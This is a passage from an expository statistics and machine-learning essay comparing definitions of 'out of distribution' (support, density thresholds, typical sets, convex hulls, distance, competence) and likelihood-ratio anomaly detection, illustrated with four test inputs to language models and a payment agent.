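In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed constructing an infinite hypothetical population and regarding the actual data as a random sample from it. This gives statisticians a way to talk about a population even when nobody has drawn a sample from one. For a coin tossed a hundred times, the population would be all the tosses that could have taken place under the same conditions. For a language model, it might be all the text that people could have written in the years the crawl covers.

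A hypothetical population is attractive because it can give a probability above zero to the question about the fnurzle, which nobody had written but somebody could have. The list of training items gives that question a probability of zero. Fisher recognised that the choice of population needs an argument, and said that practical statisticians must often ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?"

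In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2003), Richard Berk and David Freedman criticised social scientists who gather whatever data are convenient and then analyse them as though they were a random sample. If the population is defined as whatever the data would be a random sample of, the assumption of random sampling can't be wrong, but the conclusions then concern an imaginary population. Berk and Freedman wanted researchers to describe a real process that could have produced the data and to defend the claim that it resembles random sampling. They also warned that convenient data are often not independent, which is true of web pages that copy from or respond to other pages.

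Olmo 3's training data could be a random sample only of a strange population of possible writing. For the pretraining mixture, people would have to write hardly any very short pages, almost never write in a language other than English, and produce some explanations seven times in identical words. For the midtraining data, machines would have to produce more than half of the writing. Treating the data as a distorted sample of ordinary human writing is more believable, but it gives up the randomness that made the hypothetical population useful.

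One could reasonably defend Fisher's hypothetical population as a model that should be judged by how well it predicts. A developer can check its predictions on new text, but success on new web pages would support a claim about web pages, not about instructions to a payment agent.

### Why size does not make data representative

It is tempting to think that trillions of tokens must represent the web well, whatever the developer did to them. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018) why size gives so little protection. Suppose we use the average of some quantity in a sample to estimate its average in a finite population. The error is exactly

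error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity. If people who support a candidate are slightly more willing to answer a pollster, ρ is slightly above zero.

A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of randomly chosen people who would do as well as the sample in question, which is its effective sample size:

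effective sample size ≤ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to American elections. About 2.3 million people are 1 percent of the eligible voters, so f is 0.01. If ρ is only 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0101 divided by 0.000025, or roughly 400. In a close race, an estimate from 2.3 million answers would be off by about 2.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be less than a tenth of a point. The effective sample size would still be about 400 with 23 million answers from a population ten times the size and the same ρ.

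Real surveys have made this kind of error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two 2021 surveys of vaccination in India and found that the one with a typical sample of 25,000 people gave a less accurate estimate than the one with 2,700. Large American surveys overestimated vaccination too. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) calls such samples "doubly misleading", because the estimate is wrong and the stated range around it is far too narrow. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that an estimate's error, measured in multiples of its supposed standard error, grows with the square root of the sample size if f and a non-zero ρ stay fixed.

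The same reasoning applies to training data. Suppose that mathematical pages make up 10 percent of documents on the web but 20 percent of a training set. Estimating their share of the web from the training set would give an answer ten percentage points too high, whether the set contained a thousand documents or three billion. An estimate from a random sample of just nine web documents would typically be off by the same amount.

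The model can still have learned more than nine documents could teach it. The developers added the extra mathematics to improve the model, and it may well have done so. Meng's formula concerns claims about a population, such as how often the model makes mistakes on web text. If the filters mostly removed pages that would have been difficult for the model, its error rate on text held out from the mixture will underestimate its error rate on the web. Holding out more text from the same mixture won't reveal the problem.

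Because ρ is specific to the quantity being estimated, a data set can also represent a population well in one respect and badly in another. Olmo 3's mixture might give an excellent estimate of how often English writers use commas and a very poor one of how often they write Python. The formula can't be applied to the population of all text that could have been written, because nobody can say what share of that imaginary population is in the sample or how the selection was related to any other quantity.

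### The data of one training stage

The remaining candidate is the data of a single stage. Pooling all the stages in proportion to their tokens would avoid choosing one, but the number of tokens in a stage is a poor measure of its effect. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, midtraining would make up less than 2 percent of the pooled data, although it raised the model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8.

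Small details of a training stage can also matter. Olmo's developers tried adding the special markers that separate chat turns to some midtraining data, although the pretraining data had contained none. The resulting model kept producing the markers in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 percent to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46 percent.

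Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more clearly in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models the opening words "In 1960 there", replacing 1960 with many different years, and compared the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" mark the year as past, while "is", "are" and "will" mark it as present or future. The first year for which the present and future forms are more probable is the model's implicit current year. Across 13 models with only pretraining, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the date their training data ended.

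Two of these models belonged to the OLMo 2 family, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a first stage of pretraining on general web text and a later stage that introduced a specialised data mix. When the data changed, the implicit current year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 2022 to 2024 in the one with 7 billion. It stayed fairly steady within each stage. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted the verbs that followed the same opening words in samples of each stage's data, and the counts implied a move from 2020 to 2024. The stages differed in other ways, such as how strongly each batch of text changed the model, but the similar shift in the counts makes the data the most likely cause.

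Asking a model directly what year it is gave a different result. After pretraining, the smaller model's answers varied widely with the wording of the question, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After training on worked examples, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated that step with the years in the examples moved 200 years forward. The resulting model answered 2223, but its choice of verbs still implied that the present was 2022.

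Only the numbers in the examples had changed, so this is good evidence that the stated year came from the post-training data. The models in the experiment were small, and the gap between the two years may be narrower in some other models. When the researchers put a different current year in the instructions to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, its verbs moved to exactly that year in 53 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model in the same family.

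Whether an event counts as later, as in input (c), can therefore depend on the training stage. For the model with the shifted years, an event in 2100 is in the past according to its post-training data but in the future according to its pretraining data.

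## Definitions of "out of distribution" and what each says about a single input

After choosing a reference population, such as the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3, a researcher still needs a rule for deciding whether a new input falls outside it. Researchers use many rules. Some sound like rewordings of one idea, but they give conflicting answers for the four test inputs: (a) the question about the invented fnurzle, (b) one word repeated 1,700 times and followed by a question mark, (c) a question about an event after the training data end, and (d) a request that an agent approve a real payment run.

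### A different distribution

The textbook definition compares two populations. If P is the distribution behind the training data and Q is the distribution in use, the model is working out of distribution when

P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

where x is an input and y is its correct output. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. The definition has an obvious motive, since the guarantee for held-out photographs depends on P and Q being equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds a term, Δ, for the price of changing distributions:

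error under Q = error under P + Δ

On the dog-breed website, cats raised the error from 5 percent to 24 percent, so Δ was 19 percentage points. Δ can also be negative. If Labradors are easy to recognise and new users upload more of them, the distribution changes and the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Comparing two populations often can't show whether a single photograph is out of distribution. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) separates two ways in which a sample can misrepresent a population. The sample may cover only part of the range of possible inputs. If the website's training data had no puppies, for example, an uploaded photograph of a puppy would clearly be new. Or the sample may cover the whole range in the wrong proportions, as when puppies make up 1 percent of the training photographs and 30 percent of the uploads. P and Q then differ, but either could have produced any of the photographs,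 so no particular upload can be identified as out of distribution.

Taken strictly, the definition also applies almost everywhere, because P and Q become unequal if the share of Labradors rises from 10 to just 10.1 percent. The label also doesn't identify what changed. For agents that learn from reward, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* lists changes in the starting situation, in what the agent observes, in how its surroundings respond and in what earns reward. In input (d), the surroundings respond differently because approval now moves money. But that change affects every later request the agent receives, even the most routine ones.

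Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition and warn that people may believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. They propose four more specific types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. On the dog-breed website, examples might be, respectively, blurred copies of the training photographs, photographs from owners in another country, pictures of anything except dogs, and computer-generated images.

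These names make it easier to say what an experiment tested. A method that copes with blur may not help with cats, and a developer who reports success on "transformed distributions" avoids implying that it does. But the types still describe collections of inputs. A blurred photograph of a Labrador may look the same whether it comes from a deliberately blurred test set or from an ordinary user with a shaky hand.

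### Outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability. This suggests a rule that does apply to single inputs: x is out of distribution when p(x) = 0, meaning that the population could never have produced it. The rule also fits the limits of detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general if the inside and outside populations have overlapping supports, because nothing in an input that both can produce reveals which one it came from.

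For text, the rule counts either almost every input as out of distribution or none, depending on p. If p covers only the training items, only exact copies of them are in distribution. The fnurzle question is then out, and the repeated word almost certainly is too. "Who won the election?" is probably in, even when it is about a new election, because the same wording was used for earlier ones.

If p is the language model's own distribution, no input is out of distribution, not even random keystrokes. The softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability, so every sequence of tokens has a positive probability and lies within the support. Fisher's hypothetical population gives much the same result, because a person could type any of the four inputs.

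Images raise a similar difficulty, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) observe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to a set of images gives every possible image a density above zero. With a little noise from a camera sensor, the supports of animal photographs and house-number photographs overlap completely, even though the two look like separate populations.

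### Density below a threshold

If nothing has zero probability, one can ask instead whether an input is improbable. For continuous quantities, such as the exact brightness of a pixel, each single value has probability zero, so statisticians use a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. The rule is then that x is out of distribution when

p(x) ≤ λ

A developer might choose the density threshold λ so that 95 percent of the population lies above it. Such a threshold is attractive because a model that has seen few examples in a region probably hasn't learned much about it.

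In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on models that estimate the density of images. They trained one, called Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. They measured how many bits the model needed per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data.

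Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, measured on a logarithmic scale, the model gave house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as it gave pictures of the kind it was trained on. No choice of λ could reject most of the house numbers and keep most of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The same thing happened with two other types of model, and with a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density. Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the result by the averages and variances of the pixel values in the two collections.

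Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because a density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Their argument answers the objection that the models were poor and that a better one would assign the house numbers a low density.

Suppose x is the waiting time in minutes between two requests, with density e^(−x). The density is about 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.05 at x = 3, so a three-minute wait looks about 18 times rarer than a wait of 0.1 minutes. With a density threshold of λ = 0.05, 95 percent of waits are in distribution and the three-minute wait is just outside.

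Now record each wait as u = 1 − e^(−x), which is the share of waits that are shorter than x. The two waits become about 0.095 and 0.950. To find the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which u changes with x:

density of u = e^(−x) ÷ |du/dx| = e^(−x) ÷ e^(−x) = 1

Every possible wait, including these two, now has density 1. The conversion loses no information, since anyone can convert u back into minutes, but a density threshold can no longer separate the three-minute wait from the rest.

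Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, for any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities with that ranking. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In their example with ordinary pixel values, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The white pixels fill a volume a thousand times smaller, so their density equals that of the black ones. A density threshold will accept the white pixels, which stand out at once, but flag a rare dark grey that nobody would notice.

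The distribution alone gives no reason to record waiting times in minutes rather than as 1 − e^(−x). A defender of thresholds can fairly reply that minutes are the sensible unit and that nobody uses the alternative, but that judgment comes from knowing about waiting times and what they are for. The choice is less obvious for photographs, since pixel values depend on how an engineer tuned the sensor and how software compressed the file. The ratio of two populations' densities at an input doesn't depend on how the input is recorded, because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

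### What this means for text

Text is discrete, so each string has a probability rather than a density. Renumbering the strings or storing them in a different file format doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their change of coordinates therefore doesn't apply directly to text. For text, the corresponding choice is which strings to count as the same input.

Suppose people ask who won a certain election in a thousand equally common wordings. Each wording has a thousandth of the question's total probability, so a rule applied to exact strings may classify every wording as rare, even though the question is very common once strings are grouped by meaning. Capitalization, spelling, the choice of language and tokenization (cutting text into the pieces a model processes) raise the same issue. Le Lan and Dinh treat all such groupings as arbitrary, like a choice of coordinates,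 but someone who cares about meaning has a good reason to prefer one grouping to another.

Length causes a separate problem because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Almost any long passage is therefore less probable than almost any short one. If a developer sets λ using whole documents, most short requests will count as in distribution, and the rule will mainly flag long documents as out of distribution. Using the average log probability per word removes most of this effect.

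It does not help with input (b). Once a word has appeared a few hundred times in a row, a language model usually gives a high probability to another repeat. If that probability is 99.9 percent each time, all 1,700 repeats together have a probability of 0.999¹⁷⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. By comparison, a single word in a normal sentence has a probability of only 10 percent if ten words are equally likely there. The model may give the first word and the closing question mark low probabilities, but these barely affect an average over 1,700 words, so this measure rates input (b), the oddest of the four, as the most ordinary.

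### Outside the typical set

The repeated word and the house numbers both suggest that an input can be too probable. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Compared with any single sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, it is more probable by a factor of

0.6¹⁰⁰ ÷ (0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰) = 1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

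But anyone who saw 100 heads in 100 flips would suspect a different coin. Only one sequence is all heads, and its probability is less than 10⁻²². More than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they come up about 8 percent of the time.

The typical set makes this precise. Call −log₂ p(x) the surprise of x, measured in bits. The entropy H of a distribution is its average surprise. A sequence of N independent draws is typical if its surprise per draw is close to that average:

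| −(1/N) log₂ p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

For this coin, H is about 0.97 bits per toss, which is also the surprise per toss of a sequence with 60 heads in 100 tosses. With a tolerance ε of 0.1 bits, the typical set contains every sequence with 43 to 77 heads, and a run of 100 tosses falls in that range more than 99.9 percent of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence, but it is outside the typical set because its surprise is only 0.74 bits per toss.

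High-dimensional images behave similarly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a distribution centred on a plain grey image, with independent Gaussian noise in every pixel. The grey image has the highest density, but random draws almost never resemble it. With d pixel values and noise of standard deviation σ, nearly all draws lie at a distance of about σ√d from the grey image, because many small deviations add up. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, but never generated one.

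Their test for new images has four steps:

1. Average the surprise over the training images, as an estimate of H.
2. Draw many batches from held-out images and record how far each batch's average surprise is from that estimate.
3. Set ε so that 99 percent of those batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch, which may contain just one image, if its average lies further away.

The test flags inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low, and it worked in several cases where a density threshold had failed. But for the same pair of image collections, the results varied drastically with the type of model used to compute the densities.

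A more basic weakness is that the test reduces each input to one number. Sixty heads followed by forty tails has the same probability as any other sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, so it counts as typical, although nobody would take it for a series of ordinary tosses of that coin. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss an outside population whose typical set lies inside the model's own. They add that a distribution with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which makes such misses more likely. This is a problem for a model trained on poems, program code, legal notices and forum arguments, because almost any amount of surprise per word will be normal for some part of its data.

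For continuous data, whether a point is typical also depends on the coordinates. Converting the waiting times to values of u gives every point density 1 and the same surprise, so every point is typical.

This definition is the first to count the repeated word as out of distribution, because its surprise per word is far lower than usual. The fnurzle question's invented word and piled-up adjectives make it more surprising than usual, perhaps enough to put it out of distribution too. The election question and the payment request use ordinary words in an ordinary order, so they are probably in distribution.

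### Outside the convex hull

Another approach ignores probability and uses geometry. If a photograph consists of d numbers, it is a point in a space of d dimensions. The convex hull of the training photographs x₁ to x_N contains every weighted average of them:

x = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N, where no a is negative and they sum to 1

With one dimension, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. A prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and one outside it is called extrapolation. Many people expect models to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted this definition after a search of the machine learning literature found no other. It also noted that, with many dimensions, even new data from the training distribution require extrapolation.

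Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show how severe this effect is. A point lies outside the hull if there is any direction in which it is more extreme than every training point, and each added dimension provides many more directions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull if N is well above

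2^(d/2) ÷ d

and almost certainly outside if N is well below it. With 100 dimensions, that takes about 11 trillion training points. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it takes about 10⁴⁵⁹, and the training set has 50,000.

Real photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested some. They used a network that represents each picture by 512 numbers and looked at a random subset of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 92 percent of new CIFAR-10 pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 21 percent with 20 numbers and to zero with 30, though the network and the pictures stayed the same. They conclude that modern networks nearly always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to performance.

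*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the first conclusion. When a second network compresses the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few dimensions, most test items lie inside the hull. The better the classifier, the fewer dimensions the compression needs. But the paper also finds that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion, so both sides agree that where test items lie matters less than people thought.

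For a language model, someone first has to turn text into numbers. If each text is represented in thousands of dimensions, trillions of training documents are probably far too few, and all four inputs will be outside the hull. So will nearly everything else a user might type, except exact copies of training items, which are always inside it. If the representation is compressed to two or three dimensions, all four inputs could easily be inside.

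### Far from the nearest training item

A weaker geometric requirement is that a new input should be close to at least one training item. It is out of distribution when

min over i of distance(x, xᵢ) > r

This matches an everyday reason for trusting a prediction, which is that the model has seen something very like the input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* similarly describes inputs as near or far out-of-distribution according to their distance from the training set in feature space.

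Whether an input counts as out of distribution under this definition depends on the distance measure and the cut-off r. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values but nothing that matters to a person. For text, "approve the payment run" and "do not approve the payment run" have opposite meanings but differ by only two words, while "release the transfers" is close in meaning to the first and shares only one word with it.

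Engineers therefore often measure distance between a model's internal features, assuming that training has placed similar inputs close together. But the features reflect what the model had to distinguish during training. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on classifiers, argues that distance in feature space is not the same as being out of distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane, because its training did not require features that distinguish aeroplanes from either.

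The fnurzle question is far from everything in the training data when distance is measured by shared wording, but close to any question about dropping a glass ornament when it is measured by meaning. The election question and the payment request have near neighbours on either measure. The repeated word has no clear meaning to compare, though it would be close to any repetitive spam page that filtering did not remove.

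### New categories, styles and combinations

Detection research usually defines an input as out of distribution if its correct category isn't on the classifier's list, regardless of the input's density or distance. The cat on the dog-breed website is an example. This rule is clearer than most, but in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) ask whether a picture of a dog corrupted beyond recognition should still count as a dog.

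A drawing of a Labrador has a correct answer on the list but an unfamiliar style. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, describes such cases by two conditions:

p_train(x) ≠ p_new(x) and p_train(y | x) = p_new(y | x)

The inputs x have changed, but the relation between an input and its label y has not. Researchers disagree about whether to call the drawing out of distribution. Mukhoti counts it as one of two kinds of out-of-distribution sample. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a "full-spectrum" setting in which the drawing is in distribution and a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. One benchmark could therefore score the rejection as correct and another score it as an error.

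*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) similarly divides the features of text into background features, which do not depend on the label, and semantic features, which are strongly related to it. A background shift occurs when, for example, a model trained to recognise favourable film reviews is given book reviews. Words such as "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise, but the surrounding vocabulary changes. A semantic shift occurs when the new texts belong to classes absent from training. Both shifts can happen together, and which features count as background depends on the task. The word "film" is a background feature when judging whether a review is favourable, but a semantic feature when sorting reviews by subject.

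A general-purpose model has no fixed list of answers. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) calls defining out-of-distribution inputs for such a model "very difficult, if not impossible", but considers it more feasible for a particular application, where inputs irrelevant to the main task can count as out of distribution. For a company's payment agent, the fnurzle question, the repeated word and the election question would all be out of distribution. The payment run would be in distribution, and so would a fraudulent one, because approving payments is the agent's job.

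An input can be out of distribution because it combines familiar concepts in a new way. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies image generators, describes each picture by an ordered list of concepts and calls a picture out of distribution if no training picture has the same list. The picture is "compositionally" out of distribution if each of its concepts appeared in the same position in some training picture's list. It is "positionally" out of distribution if that isn't true but the same concepts appeared in a different order. For example, every training picture might have a blue shape in front of a red one, while the new picture has a red shape in front of a blue one.

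The fnurzle fits the compositional case, since each of its properties is familiar but the combination presumably isn't. Calling it a new combination is more useful than calling it "unseen", because it identifies what the model has to do, which is combine familiar properties. But whether an input counts as a new combination depends on the list of concepts. With a long enough list, every picture is a new combination, much as adding details to Charles Shonubi's reference class left only Shonubi in it. The request in input (d) is new if the list includes "the reply moves real money", but not if the list covers only the wording.

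### Beyond the model's competence

Most people who ask whether an input is out of distribution want to know whether the model will get it wrong. Guérin and colleagues propose asking that directly. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, the model's scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and an input is "out of model scope" if it lies outside this set. Two models with the same training data can have different scopes, because they make different mistakes.

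Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 image classifier. As they brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. If the images at the first step count as out of distribution, a perfect detector will reject four correct answers for every mistake it stops, and if they don't, it will let all the mistakes through. It will also let through the 6 percent of the original images that the classifier gets wrong, since those are in distribution by any ordinary standard.

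Guérin and colleagues tested this with 27 collections of outside images and two network designs. They found that a detector that is very good at spotting outside images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by this ability doesn't identify the one that catches errors best. Detectors also improved when the researchers first removed the training images that the classifier got wrong. Even the training data, which is unquestionably in distribution, can include inputs outside the model's competence.

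Engineers of physical systems have reached similar positions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out of distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by whether we can rely on a model's predictions and uncertainty estimates. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) apply the question to the whole robot instead of its learned component. By that standard, a payment agent's mistake matters less if a second check stops the transfer.

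The main difficulty is that Ω(x) isn't available when the input arrives, which is why the model is needed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a substitute for Ω(x) in a system that helps land aircraft. The system's developers identify the internal features on which its predictions depend, then discard any prediction for which those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This is possible for one task with known features, but a general-purpose model would need a list of features for every task its users might bring.

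Defining the term by competence also means that it can't explain errors. "The model failed because the input was out of distribution" becomes "the model failed because it was wrong", so a developer can use the label to record errors but not to predict them.

For open-ended questions, competence depends on what counts as a correct answer. The model answered the fnurzle question sensibly, so that input is in scope. For the election question, a guess at the winner may be wrong, but "my information ends before that date" is correct if the developer accepts that reply. It is unclear what would count as a correct reply to the repeated word. For the payment run, the right decision depends on whether the payments are genuine, which may not be clear from the wording of the request. Two requests with the same wording can have opposite correct answers, so Ω(x) only makes sense if x includes the invoices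 and account records.

### Verdicts on the four inputs

The table uses the pretraining mixture as the reference population, except in the row about the payment agent's task. Entries that involve probability, typicality or distance are estimated from the arguments above, not measured.

Nearly every request is out of distribution if the definition requires an exact copy in the training data or a position inside the data's convex hull in thousands of dimensions, while every request is in distribution if the model only has to give it some probability. None of these definitions would help a developer decide which requests to send to a person. The other definitions do divide the inputs, but they can give different results for the same one. For example, the repeated word is in distribution by probability but not by typicality. The payment run is the only one of the four inputs that could cost the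 company money, and definitions based only on wording tend to count it as in distribution.

| Definition of "out" | (a) Fnurzle | (b) Repeated word | (c) Later event | (d) Payment run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a different distribution | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Not an exact copy of a training item | Out | Out | In, if the wording is common | Out, unless it copies an email |
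| Zero probability under the model | In | In | In | In |
| Low average probability per word | Borderline | In | In | In |
| Outside the typical set | Borderline | Out | In | In |
| Outside the convex hull, with thousands of dimensions | Out | Out | Out, unless copied | Out, unless copied |
| Far from every training item in wording | Out | Out | In | In |
| Far from every training item in meaning | In | Unclear | In | In |
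| New style | In | Out | In | In |
| New combination of concepts | Out | Out | Out, if the date is on the list | Out, if real money is on the list |
| Irrelevant to the payment agent's task | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Beyond the model's competence | In | No agreed answer | Out, if it guesses wrongly | Depends on the payments and the decision |

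## How the comparison population decides which inputs are anomalous

A density threshold compares an input with a single population, the one taken to be normal. Anomaly detection can also be a choice between two populations, the normal one and the one that anomalous inputs are assumed to come from. A spam filter works this way, because its developer has examples of both genuine mail and spam. In most detectors, the second population is unstated, but it affects the results as much as the first.

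### Two populations instead of one

Suppose that normal inputs come from a distribution p_in and odd ones from p_out. Flagging an input x adds p_in(x) to the share of normal inputs that cause false alarms, and p_out(x) to the share of odd inputs caught. A developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms should therefore start with the inputs that catch the most per false alarm. Those are the ones with the highest likelihood ratio:

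LR(x) = p_out(x) ÷ p_in(x)

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test catches more odd inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the same score through Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs is odd, then

P(odd | x) = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − α) ÷ (α × LR(x))]

and this probability rises with the ratio.

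Developers rarely know p_out. Christopher Bishop, a machine learning researcher, suggested in 1994 that they use a constant, which treats odd inputs as equally likely to turn up anywhere. If p_out(x) = c, the ratio is c ÷ p_in(x), so

LR(x) > t exactly when p_in(x) < c ÷ t

This is a density threshold, with λ = c ÷ t. Anyone who flags low-density inputs is therefore testing, even if unintentionally, for anomalies spread evenly over all possible inputs. Nearly all such images would look like random coloured dots, and nearly all such texts would look like random keystrokes. Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the scale. For example, waiting times spread evenly when measured in minutes are not spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

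A threshold that catches random dots may not catch photographs of house numbers. Zhang and Wischik show with a one-dimensional example that even a perfect model of the normal data would not solve this problem. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalous values follow a narrower curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. The anomalous values cluster where the normal density is highest, so a density threshold accepts them. The likelihood ratio of the narrower curve to the wider one is 10 at the centre and falls below 1 at about 0.22 on either side, so a ratio test with the narrower curve as the alternative flags values near zero, which the threshold treats as most normal.

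### A bank and the web

A hypothetical bank flags a message to its support model if that kind of message makes up less than 0.1 percent of the reference population. The bank could use either a web-scale training mixture or its own past support messages as the reference.

| Kind of input | Share of web mixture | Share of bank's messages | Judged against the mixture | Judged against the messages | Mixture share ÷ message share |
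|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 10% | 0.01% | Normal | Flagged | 1,000 |
| Complaint about a card fee | 0.001% | 20% | Flagged | Normal | 1/20,000 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio when the bank's messages are normal and the web mixture is the alternative. Reversing these roles inverts the ratios, to 1/1,000 for code and 20,000 for the complaint, so the two inputs swap labels although neither the inputs nor the rule has changed.

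With a ratio of 1,000, the chance that a message is a stray still depends on how common strays are. If one message in 1,000 comes from the web population instead of from a customer, a message containing source code has about a 50 percent chance of being a stray. If only one in 100,000 comes from the web population, the chance is about 1 percent.

If the bank sorted the fee complaints into 1,000 equally common kinds, each kind would make up 0.02 percent of the messages, and all the complaints would count as rare, like the election question with its thousand wordings. The ratio between the complaints' share of the bank's messages and their share of the web mixture is steadier. If complaints in the web mixture divide in the same way, both shares fall by a factor of 1,000 and the ratio doesn't change.

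Changing only the alternative can matter just as much. Suppose the bank worries about fraudsters, and 40 percent of their messages pose as complaints about a card fee while 0.01 percent contain source code. The ratio is now 2 for the complaint and 1 for the code, so the complaint has become more suspicious than the code. If fraudsters copied customers' wording in the same proportions, every ratio would be 1 and no test of the wording could tell the two groups apart. An agent deciding whether to approve a payment run may face nearly the same situation.

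### No detector works against every alternative

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector judging single inputs can catch everything abnormal, even if the developer knows the normal distribution exactly. The developer therefore has to choose an alternative.

A detector reduces each input to a score, and different inputs usually share a score. We can therefore construct a second population by moving the total probability of the inputs with a given score onto just a few of them, and doing the same for other scores. The new population's scores have the same distribution as the normal population's. Wherever the developer sets the cut-off, the detector flags equal shares of both populations, so it distinguishes them no better than guessing would.

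For example, the bank's detector might give the same score to 1,000 differently worded complaints that customers send equally often. An attacker who always sends the same one of these complaints, and otherwise behaves like a customer, produces the same distribution of scores as customers do. Staff looking at a month of messages would soon notice the repetition. The theorem concerns detectors that score each input alone, as a detector must when it is used to decide whether a model should answer a request.

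Many of the populations that a given detector fails against are contrived, and a detector that fails only against those could still be very useful. But the theorem means that a claim to detect out-of-distribution inputs is incomplete unless it lists the alternative populations it covers. Even the likelihood ratio is the best test only against the alternative whose density is in its numerator.

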